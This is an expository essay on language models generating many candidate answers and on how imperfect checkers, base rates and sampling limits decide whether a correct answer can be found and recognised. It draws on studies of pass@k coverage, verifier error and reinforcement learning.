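# Needle-in-a-Haystack Search by Language Models: Finding Valuable Answers That Users Cannot Recognise as Correct

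## What it means to have an answer and not recognise it

Needle-in-a-haystack search by a language model means having the model produce many possible answers to a hard question, in the hope that at least one is right, and then looking for that one. Producing the answers is cheap. Finding the right one can be hard or even impossible, because the person who asked often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. (The same phrase also names a test of whether a model can retrieve one sentence from a very long document, which is a different subject.)

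Suppose a model lists 1,000 treatments for a disease. One works and the other 999 do nothing, but the model gives an equally plausible explanation of why each should help. A physician who reads the whole list is little better off than before, since she has a one in a thousand chance of picking the treatment that works. In a sense she has the cure, but she can't use it to help her patients because she can't tell which one it is.

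Some vocabulary helps here. The *generator* is whatever produces the possible answers, in this case a language model. A *candidate* is one proposed answer, right or wrong. A *checker* is whatever accepts, rejects or ranks candidates: software, an experiment, a person or another model. The *base rate* is the share of candidates that are correct before any checking, which for the physician is 0.1%. Her prospects then depend on two factors:

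P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is chosen, given that it exists)

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the same identity in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* and reasonably call it elementary accounting. It holds because a correct choice can only come from a list that contains a correct entry. *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) points out that the identity is exact whenever the final answer must be one of the candidates. It fails if someone combines three wrong candidates into a right answer. For the physician, the first factor is 1 and the second is 0.001.

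The accounting is useful because a final score doesn't show which factor caused a failure. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of an AI agent working on a mathematical proof. In one run, the agent never produces a correct proof. In the other, it has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision instead. Both runs score zero, but more attempts might fix the first, while the second needs a better way of choosing which proof to submit.

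Yang and colleagues also measured how much selection alone can matter. Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, which gave 500 sets of candidates. When each model read its own three programs and picked one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the researchers instead chose from the same saved programs whichever passed the most of the worked examples supplied with the problem, 453 were correct. The gap somewhat exaggerates how badly the models judged, because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the models' total from 376 to 437.

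What if the physician has a perfect test but can only afford to run it a few times? *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) works out this case. With K candidates, exactly one of them correct, and q tests, the chance that a test hits the right candidate is q/K. If every test comes back negative she guesses among the K − q that remain. The two routes to success add up to

q/K + (K − q)/K × 1/(K − q) = (q + 1)/K

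Ten perfect tests on 1,000 treatments therefore give her a 1.1% chance, and she needs 949 tests to reach 95%. She needs far fewer tests if the candidates have structure that a test can exploit. If each candidate is a combination of yes-or-no features, and a test can settle each feature separately, six tests are enough to find the right one of 64 candidates, while testing whole candidates takes 60 tests to pass 95%. Lists of drugs often lack such structure, depending on the biology.

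### Meno's question

This puzzle appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates proposes to inquire into what virtue is, though he admits that he does not know. Meno asks how he will search for something he does not know and how, if he finds it, he will "ever know that this is the thing which you did not know". Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which a man who knows the answer has no need to inquire, and a man who does not know it cannot, because he does not know what to look for.

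Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and learning is recollection, but his demonstration is more helpful than the doctrine. He shows an untaught slave boy a square with sides of two feet and asks for the side of a square with twice the area, which is eight square feet. The boy proposes four feet, counts the area, and gets sixteen. He then proposes three feet and gets nine. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy counts the area of the square built on it and gets eight. The boy never proposes the right side himself, but he can check all three candidates because the question specified the area and he knows how to count it.

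*Discussion* (Simon, 1976) gives more or less the modern answer to Meno. It rejects the premise that someone who knows what he is looking for has no problem left, and sets out conditions under which that premise is false. For example, anyone who can do arithmetic can test a proposed solution to an equation, but the equation does not provide the solution.

Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, find three levels of difficulty in philosophers' attempts to define a concept such as knowledge. Coming up with a definition that has no counterexamples is extremely hard, finding a counterexample to somebody else's definition is moderately hard, and seeing that a given counterexample is genuine is trivial. Their explanation is that the harder tasks contain many rounds of the easier ones. If they are right, a philosopher can see at once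 that a definition is wrong when someone shows her a counterexample, but she cannot see in the same way that a definition is right, because it may have counterexamples that nobody has found yet.

The physician faces a practical version of Meno's problem. She knows she is looking for a treatment after which patients recover, but she cannot tell by reading whether a treatment meets that test.

### Discovery and justification

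Philosophers of science draw a distinction that corresponds fairly closely to the one between generator and checker. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, credits Hans Reichenbach with coining the terms in 1938, with "context of discovery" referring to how scientists actually arrive at a theory and "context of justification" to the reasons that support it. The idea is older than the terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, William Whewell had by 1840 separated the "happy thought", for which he believed no rules could exist, from the work of developing and verifying it. Karl Popper made the sharpest distinction, holding that how a new idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology and that the logic of science concerns only the tests the idea must then face.

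On Popper's view, a language model is a legitimate source of hypotheses, however it produces them. Duede (2022) takes a similar position in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Nobody can follow the inner workings of a large neural network, but that opacity does no harm as long as scientists use the outputs to direct their attention to promising hypotheses. It becomes a problem when they treat an output as a finding, because a finding needs reasons to support it.

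*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) objects that the two contexts are often intertwined. Scientists' methods for finding ideas already depend on track records and on judgements about when an output is reliable enough to act on. The objection has some force for anyone with 1,000 candidates and money for 50 tests. She has to decide whether to run any tests and which 50 candidates to choose, and where the candidates came from is surely relevant to both decisions. Popper could reply that this concerns the economics of research, not its logic. That is true, but the economics determine whether the working treatment is ever tested.

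### Alexander's box

In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) imagines a black box that produces a scientific hypothesis whenever someone presses a button. Half of the hypotheses are false, and half are true and as important as relativity. Alexander thinks the box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world. He guesses that this would still be true if only 10% or 1% of the hypotheses were right, and that even 0.1% "seems pretty good", because people could ask it for cancer cures and try them all on rats and volunteers.

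He gives no formula, but one is easy to supply. Let p be the base rate, V the value of a true hypothesis and c the cost of one test that never errs. Each test costs c and brings in pV on average, so testing everything pays when

p × V > c, or equivalently p > c/V

If each hypothesis has probability p of being true and each test costs c, finding one true hypothesis takes 1/p tests on average and costs c/p. To use invented figures, a working treatment might be worth $1 billion, and each test might cost $100,000 if it is a laboratory assay or $50 million if it is a clinical trial.

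| Base rate | Tests per success | Cost per success, $100,000 test | Cost per success, $50 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $200,000 | $100 million |
| 10% | 10 | $1 million | $500 million |
| 1% | 100 | $10 million | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 million | $50 billion |

With the cheap test, the box makes money at all four of Alexander's rates, and would do so down to one true hypothesis in 10,000. With the expensive test, 5% of hypotheses must be true for the box to break even, so it loses money at 1%. If the cure is worth $1 trillion, the threshold for the expensive test falls to 0.005%. Alexander's guess is therefore reasonable for sufficiently valuable discoveries, but much less so for ordinary ones with expensive trials.

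All of this assumes that a reliable test exists. Alexander more or less says so when he writes that the failures are easy to discard and that having an original idea is much harder than judging one. His example is Isaac Newton, whose theory of gravity physicists took up without wasting time on his Bible codes. But physicists could check gravity against the planets. Without such a test, the formula doesn't apply, because nobody can collect V even though the true hypotheses are still in the pile. An unreliable test is an intermediate case. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that success then has a ceiling, however many candidates the generator adds.

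Alexander also concedes that 99 stupid ideas should make a reader more suspicious of the hundredth, and that people who cannot tell when others are wrong should stick to sources with a good record. One commenter regretted having used the same argument to recommend an unreliable thinker. The commenter still thought honest thinkers were worth hearing despite some mistaken hypotheses, but worried about lies and manipulation, which can disrupt people's thinking for long and damaging periods. Alexander largely agreed, at least about meeting such thinkers in person. The formula can include this kind of harm. If a wrong candidate does harm h on average before the test exposes it, the condition becomes pV > c + (1 − p)h. At a base rate of 0.1%, with the $1 billion prize and the cheap test, the box is no longer worth using once h exceeds about $900,000.

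### Which factor is the bottleneck?

Participants in a 2025 exchange on the online forum LessWrong disagreed about which of the two factors holds language models back. One argued that a mediocre source of ideas is good enough if it is cheap, because one idea among thousands is bound to be promising.

Another participant replied that thousands is probably too few. A program that strings words together at random will not produce a good poem in a thousand tries, even if an excellent judge picks the best one. Even the simplest scientific hypothesis, "X increases Y by mechanism Z", has 1,000 versions if there are ten options for each letter, and the number grows exponentially as hypotheses get more complex. The participant also raised the problem of checking answers. Perhaps a diet of broccoli and peanut butter cures cancer, but it is unclear how a language model could find that out without an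 experiment.

Another objection was that the optimistic claim was false for big enough ideas, since no model had yet proved an interesting conjecture in mathematics. The reply was that one of a model's 1,000 approaches might well be promising, but nobody would know which.

The remark about mathematics is now out of date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. So the first factor is clearly not zero for important mathematical questions. This does not settle the dispute for cancer diets, because a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, which isn't possible for a claim about diet.

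*Novel Idea Generation in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, argues that choosing among ideas is the bottleneck. In a small experiment, the author had a model propose three solutions to a problem such as climate change, pick the most interesting, write three variations on it and pick again, for ten rounds. This produced no great idea. The author blames the model's judgement but admits that the ideas it had to choose from may also have been poor. Separating the two explanations would require someone who could tell whether any of the discarded ideas were good.

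### Understanding, certification and trust

"Recognising" an answer can mean several things, and a user may have one without the others. She may *understand* why the answer is right, like a pharmacologist who knows how a drug acts on the body. She may have a *certified check*, meaning that a procedure she has reason to rely on has tested this particular answer and passed it. A regulator with a sound trial result has such a check, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Or she may *trust the source* because it has been right before, which is all most patients can do.

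A user may accept an answer because they understand it, because it passed a certified check, or because they trust its source. If the answer is right, any of these is enough to act on. Near the end of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who has never been to Larisa but has a correct opinion about the road is as good a guide as one who has travelled it. But he adds that true opinions run away unless "fastened by the tie of the cause". A user who understands an answer can adapt it when circumstances change and explain to a sceptic why it holds. A certified check covers only the claim that was checked. Trust is weaker still, because it rests on the source's other answers, and a source that is reliable on easy questions may be unreliable on a hard one.

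People therefore naturally want certification for answers they cannot understand themselves, but its availability depends heavily on the field. Cory-Wright observes in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that physics relies on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, biology on laboratory testing, and medicine on clinical trials, and that no single framework can verify every scientific claim. Proof software checks every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can follow it. Laboratory experiments and trials are slower and more expensive, and they sometimes give wrong results. For many questions, the only check is a person who reads the answer and forms an opinion. If she cannot judge the answer alone, she can use structured help, such as a debate between two models or a breakdown of the answer into smaller steps, or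 she can fall back on trusting the source.

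## Whether the right answer is among the candidates

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a different answer on every run, and each run is a *sample*. If one sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, then all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is correct is the *coverage*, which papers usually call pass@N or pass@k:

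coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries on average. Drawing 1,000 samples then gives a coverage of 63% rather than 100%, because some sets of 1,000 contain more than one correct answer and others contain none. Reaching 50% takes 693 samples, and reaching 95% takes 2,995. The physician's list of 1,000 treatments, by contrast, was certain to contain the one that works.

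| Samples | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

For small p, coverage depends almost entirely on the product of p and N, so a model that is one-tenth as likely to be right on each sample needs about ten times as many samples to reach the same coverage.

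### Ten thousand attempts per problem

AlphaCode, an early system for competitive programming, kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) then measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, more systematically. It tested a range of models on five sets of problems, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. An even smaller model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short answers. Sampling a weaker model several times could also cost less than sampling a stronger one once. On a set of real software bugs, five attempts per bug by an inexpensive model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug by Claude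 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, fixed 26.7% for $51.

But more attempts didn't always help. None of the eight Pythia models tested on CodeContests solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data contained less code. Their p may still have been above zero. If it had been 0.03% on some problem, there would still have been a 5% chance that all 10,000 attempts failed. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible answer from a very rare one, so the practical question is whether a correct answer turns up within a feasible number of attempts.

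When tests or proof software could check the candidates, higher coverage meant more solved problems. Without such checks, majority votes and models trained to score answers mostly failed to pick out correct answers that were rare among the candidates.

### Why averages mislead

The coverage formula holds for a single problem, so using a success rate averaged over many problems can give badly wrong results. Gemma-2B's average success rate on CodeContests was 0.02%, which would give 86% coverage after 10,000 samples if every problem were equally hard for it. The actual coverage was 7.1%.

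*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a less extreme case. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves 27% of MATH problems on average. If it had a 27% chance on every problem, coverage after ten tries would be 96%. Measured coverage is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Most of those 44 can be solved with more samples. Brown and colleagues found that coverage on the same problems reached 82.9% after 100 samples and 98.4%, or all but two problems, after 10,000. Switching to another model may not help much, since models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

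*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem per sample, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one sample per problem, but after ten samples A's coverage is 99.9% and B's is still 50%. Anyone planning a large search therefore needs to know how success rates vary from problem to problem, which can't be learned from one sample per problem.

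Real models fall somewhere in between, and coverage then improves in a fairly regular way. On any one problem the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with N, but the average over many problems improves much more slowly. It roughly follows a power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and the problems. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems that are still unsolved.

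Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to a heavy tail of very hard problems. After N samples, a model has probably solved the problems whose per-sample success rate p is well above 1/N and probably not those with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/N. If that share shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^b, so does the unsolved share, even though the chance of failing each individual problem falls exponentially with N. With b = 0.5, for example, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many samples.

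Schaeffer and colleagues also prove roughly the converse, that a power law in the average implies a tail of this shape. This is useful for forecasting. In their tests on synthetic data, estimating the distribution of p and calculating the curve from it took 100 to 10,000 times less compute than extrapolating the curve directly.

### Lucky answers

If the answer is short, a generator can also hit it by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has p = 0.001 and reaches 63% coverage with 1,000 guesses. Dragoi and colleagues found a real case in a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, where a small model reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples. They suggest counting only the problems that a model solves in at least some minimum share of its samples. This removes lucky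 guesses, but a high enough minimum also removes genuine solutions that appear once in 1,000 samples, which a needle-in-a-haystack search is meant to find.

A long proof, unlike a short answer, is almost impossible to guess. If it takes 50 steps and a guesser has ten plausible options at each, only one of which works, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 10^(−50), and no feasible number of samples will help. Coverage on short answers therefore overstates ability by counting lucky guesses, a problem that coverage on complete proofs does not have.

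How much coverage overstates ability seems to vary a lot. Brown and colleagues read 105 derivations that had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to correct answers on grade-school word problems, and over 90% were sound. The problem looks much worse in geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), a model's coverage of hard problems rose from 24.2% with one sample to 68.9% with 16. Yue and Qu took one derivation with the correct answer for each of 195 problems and had a stronger model judge it without knowing which answers were correct. The stronger model found only 12 of the derivations supported. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, though other derivations of the same answers might have been better. An unsound derivation won't help a user recognise that its answer is correct.

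### Borges's library

In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" (1941), a library holds every possible book of 410 pages. Each page has 40 lines of about 80 characters, and there are 25 symbols, so there are about 25^1,312,000 books. If a cure for some disease can be described in 410 pages, the library has it, but it also has a book for every way of getting the cure wrong, so the library is useless despite its perfect coverage. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, any language model that gives every text some probability will also eventually produce the right one.

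Information theory measures the remaining work in bits. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidate texts, so picking one of 2^n equally likely texts takes n bits. For one of Borges's books, that is about 6.1 million bits, the same number needed to specify every character in the book. A reader who could direct the librarian to the right book could therefore have written it himself. A random generator leaves the checker to supply all the information needed to identify the right text.

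A good generator does most of the work in advance. When the right answer has probability p, picking it out takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Take a particular program of 300 characters, with 100 possible characters in each position. Finding it among random strings takes about 2,000 bits, but if a model writes it once in 10,000 tries, only 13 are left. (Usually many programs would do the job, so the first figure is too high in practice, but random typing would still be hopeless.)

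A checker that tests candidates one at a time gets far less than one bit of information from most tests, because nearly all of them come back negative. Getting ten bits may take about 1,000 tests rather than ten, and each additional bit from the generator halves that number. If each trial costs $50 million, raising the share of candidate treatments that work from 0.1% to 0.2% saves $25 billion on average per working treatment. Such a small improvement in the candidates can be worth more than a lot of extra sampling.

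### Combining ideas

Many new ideas connect two old ones. Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Most of these combinations are worthless, and a user can't ask for the valuable ones because she doesn't know which they are.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern proposes a way to search combinations of ideas. A program would repeatedly draw two random items from a store of knowledge and have a model look for a connection that isn't obvious. A second model, the critic, would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Ideas that scored well would be added to the store, where they could be drawn again. Gwern thinks this makes it less important to search triples directly, since an idea that came from a useful pair can later be combined with a third. Adding ideas to the store also makes the search hard to exhaust, because each idea added to a store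 of 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs.

The essay starts from the claim that language models have never made a genuine breakthrough, which is no longer true after the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. The proposal doesn't depend on that claim, but its cost is a bigger problem. Gwern guesses, by analogy with the human brain, that background search might take up to about 20 times as much computing as ordinary use, and expects that few users would pay this "daydreaming tax". But the economics depend on the cost per valuable idea, and nobody has measured how many pairs contain one.

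The proposal also assumes that a model can judge ideas better than it can produce them. Gwern wonders whether something more reliable should review ideas before the program saves them. The extra review seems wise, because a bad idea that gets past the critic will contaminate others.

### Does reinforcement learning widen the range?

Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. This training clearly raises p on many problems. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets models produce answers they could not produce before, and nearly all of their evidence comes from fairly small open models.

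The dispute grew after *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning made correct samples more likely but reduced the number of problems a model could solve given many samples. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, success with one sample rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of puzzles solved at least once in 256 samples fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. Step 50 is a fairer starting point than the untrained model, which mostly failed to follow the answer format. The earlier version is better for someone who can easily check 256 answers, although the later one is better for someone who can check only one.

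The loss is mostly in how solutions begin. An opening that the model rarely tries earns little reward, so training makes it rarer still. The later version could still complete solutions with neglected openings, but it rarely began them unprompted. When Zhou and Li supplied such an opening, for example "4 ×", it completed a valid solution of that kind 21% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint.

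Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same lack of variety in AIME answers. In 16 attempts at a problem, the starting model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model 3.2, nearly all variations on "Alright, I have this problem". The researchers then combined the models, generating each answer with the starting model and using the trained model's token only where the two preferred different ones, about 4% of the time. The combination kept 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy, and with 256 samples it solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. Accuracy can therefore rise without this narrowing, although running two models at once takes a lot of computation.

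Other studies measure how often training produces answers the model could not reach before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions they started from, and counted a problem as newly reachable if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. After subtracting cases that went the other way, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as gains after Yang drew more samples or read the answers.

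Luck probably explains only part of the starting models' success. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that starting models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the researchers also required a sound derivation, as judged by another model, the trained model led at every number of samples up to 1,024. But the 2025 study that began the dispute also checked derivations, on hard questions that the starting model had answered correctly, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 questions in one group and 5 of 6 in another. The Countdown result doesn't depend on derivations, since an expression that makes 24 is a complete solution however the model found it.

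Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to reach new answers because it usually compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If they all fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing. When each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, this happens to 98.4% of groups of 16. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by giving models a few worked solutions from a teacher before each round of training, for problems at or just beyond the edge of what they could solve. Coverage with 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method did widen coverage, but the teacher supplied some of what the models had lacked.

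Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions, f and g, but had never seen f(g(x)) learned the combination through reinforcement learning. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) similarly reports that a model learned patterns in Countdown that the researchers had removed from its training puzzles. Before training, the model had very rarely used these patterns on the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had only the separate skills did not improve at all, while models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve longer chains.

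Qu's own experiments on three small models suggest how these results fit together. Models that could carry out every step reliably still failed to improve if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples that combined the steps, enough for the models to succeed occasionally, made large gains possible. Nobody can supply such examples for a question that has never been answered, so the first success has to come from sampling, perhaps after practice on easier questions of the same kind.

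## Choosing among candidates with a checker that makes mistakes

Suppose the physician gets a cheap laboratory test that passes 90% of the treatments that work, but also 1% of those that don't. If she runs it on all 1,000 treatments, about ten useless ones pass and the working one probably does too, for a shortlist of around 11. If she picks from it at random, her chance of choosing the working treatment is still below 10%. Useless treatments outnumber the working one by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate fills most of the shortlist with them. The same thing happens when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease and most of the positive results are false alarms.

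### The precision ceiling

Three rates determine how much such a checker helps: the base rate p, the *true acceptance rate* τ (the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts) and the *false acceptance rate* f (the share of wrong candidates that it accepts). The chance that a random candidate is correct and also passes is

a = τp

Wrong candidates pass with probability f(1 − p), so the chance that a random candidate passes at all is

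s = a + f(1 − p)

Among the candidates that pass, a share a/s is correct. If the user draws N independent candidates, the chance that none passes is (1 − s)^N, and the search then ends without an answer. Otherwise she picks one of the passing candidates at random and is right with probability a/s. Altogether,

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves this formula and extends it to several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, the *precision ceiling*. Beyond that point, extra candidates only lengthen the shortlist, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion as before. The table uses a base rate of 0.1% and a true acceptance rate of 90%.

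| False acceptance rate | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.2% | 40% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 8.6% | 57% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.0001% | 8.6% | 59% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The ceiling is easier to remember as odds. On the shortlist, the odds that a candidate is correct are

p/(1 − p) × τ/f

so the checker multiplies the original odds by τ/f. The physician starts at 1 to 999, and her test multiplies this by 90, which gives about 1 to 11. For even odds, f has to be about as low as the base rate, and for 90% it has to be about a tenth of the base rate. Someone looking for a one-in-a-million answer therefore needs a checker that accepts fewer than one in a million wrong ones. Proof software comes close to this standard, but few other checkers do.

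With 100 candidates, false acceptance rates of 0.1% and 0.0001% give almost the same result, because the checker accepts hardly any wrong candidates at either rate. With 10,000 candidates, the results are 47% and 99.9%. A small pilot can therefore be a poor guide to a large search. Dorner and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *ROC-N-Reroll* for checkers with adjustable strictness. Accuracy depends on the whole curve that relates τ to f, and results from small searches generally cannot predict the results of large ones.

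Rejecting correct candidates does much less damage than accepting wrong ones. If τ drops from 90% to 45% in the last row of the table, the ceiling only falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, although the search needs about twice as many candidates to reach it. A strict checker therefore does little harm when more candidates are easy to generate, but does more when there are few. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example with real software bugs. With one attempt per bug, filtering through a checker lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter check with four or more.

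A checker with a low ceiling can still be very valuable if a better test follows it. In the example of Alexander's box, finding one working treatment at a base rate of 0.1% took $50 billion of clinical trials, at $50 million each. Suppose a $100,000 assay with the physician's error rates screens the candidates first. On average, 1,111 assays put one working treatment and 11 useless ones on the shortlist. The assays cost $111 million and the trials about $605 million. If the trials are error-free, this total of $716 million finds a treatment worth $1 billion.

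### Where votes and scores level off

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, points out that many studies report only coverage, although users receive only one answer. The *generation-verification gap* is coverage minus the rate at which the system picks a correct candidate.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to their MATH problems: taking the most common final answer, taking the answer with the highest score from a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers), and holding a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and accuracy grew from about 42 to 57 percentage points.

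Voting levels off because more samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. A vote among ten samples may come out right by luck, but a vote among 10,000 will almost certainly come out wrong. Taking more samples therefore doesn't help voting find a rare correct answer. A reward model could in principle find one, but only if no wrong answer scores higher, and a larger set of samples contains more wrong answers that might.

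Newer systems close much more of the gap, at least when correct answers are common. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, try to fix 500 software bugs. One attempt per bug fixed 67.0% of them, and with eight attempts per bug, at least one attempt was correct for 79.0%. Other model calls, without access to the tests used for the final score, then rejected the candidates that looked wrong and compared the rest in pairs. The candidates that won the most comparisons fixed 76.4% of the bugs, which was 78.3% of the possible gain over a single attempt. Of the bugs that remained, 89% had no correct fix among the eight attempts, so a better checker would have helped with few of them.

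The information available to the checker also matters. In a test with a different generator, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the candidates the same and gave the comparing model access to the rest of the software. This raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%. Extra samples can't substitute for this kind of information, because they don't show which candidate is correct.

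### When a wrong answer does harm

The success formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan dropped this assumption in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models generate programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, until one passed the tests supplied with the task. They then used a larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. One faulty program was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because their lists contained only whole numbers.

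A correct program earned one point, and a faulty one that passed incurred a penalty of between zero and eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though attempts carried no penalty of their own. When the penalty for a faulty program was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

Why would there be a best number of attempts, if each one is as good as the last? On a single task with cost c, the average gain is

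(1 − (1 − s)^N) × (a/s − c(1 − a/s))

The second bracket doesn't depend on N. It is positive when the precision ceiling exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4, and more attempts are then always better. If it is negative, no attempt is worth making. A limit such as five attempts makes sense only across a mixture of tasks, because the first few attempts solve the easy ones and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be faulty. The physician's precision ceiling is 8.3%, so choosing a treatment at random from the shortlist is worthwhile only if the harm from a useless treatment is less than about 9% of the benefit from the working one.

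Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that pass the original tests are more often faulty if a weak model wrote them. Yet *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the tests are better at catching weak models' mistakes. Across 17 models, the share of faulty programs that passed the HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Both findings can be true because weak models write more faulty programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are faulty, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

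This matters for anyone who upgrades the generator and keeps the old checker. A stricter threshold may be enough for reward models, which give a score, but a fixed set of tests has no threshold to adjust. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. After the researcher reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did.

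### Combining weak checkers

Combining several checkers can work much better than using one if their errors are independent. Suppose the physician requires a treatment to pass three independent tests, each as good as her first. Together they accept 73% of working treatments but only 0.0001% of useless ones, which raises the ceiling from 8.3% to 99.9%.

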